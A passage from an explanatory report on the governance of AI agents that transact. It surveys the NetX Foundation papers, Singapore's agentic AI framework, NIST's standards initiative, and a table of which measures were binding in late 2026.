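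*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) sets out a larger version of the same division, in which the work runs inside secure enclaves. It uses a cross-border financial settlement as an example but calls this a "design-level case study", so the example explains how the system should work and isn't evidence that it does. Both papers come from the NetX Foundation, and Ruan's builds the system around NetX's blockchain and token.

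### What governments had done by late 2026

Singapore published early guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, describes a framework of recommended technical and other measures. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government updated the framework on May 20 with feedback from industry and real cases. The update covers systems of several agents, agents from third parties, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

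In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which aims to help agents act securely for their users and work with one another. NIST organises technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, but it lets industry lead the writing of standards. This approach could help produce shared formats for identity and permissions, but industry has less reason to write standards that limit its own market power.

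Neither initiative is law. The rules that already bind agent traders are mostly general ones that legislators wrote for people and companies.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| US and EU law against price-fixing | Binding |
| US law that allows software to form contracts | Binding |
| California's AB 316, which stops firms from blaming the AI itself | Binding in California |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance |
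| NIST's standards initiative | Work towards voluntary standards |
| The framework by Reid and colleagues | Research that commits Australia's government to nothing |
| UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting | No force until a country enacts it |
| The AI AGENT Act | A bill introduced in the US Senate |

Guidance can still affect what firms have to do. A buyer can write Singapore's recommendations into a contract, an insurer can make them a condition of cover, and a court may consult them when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care. But these routes work only for firms that sign contracts, buy insurance or can be found and sued, so an anonymous seller on an open registry can ignore the guidance.
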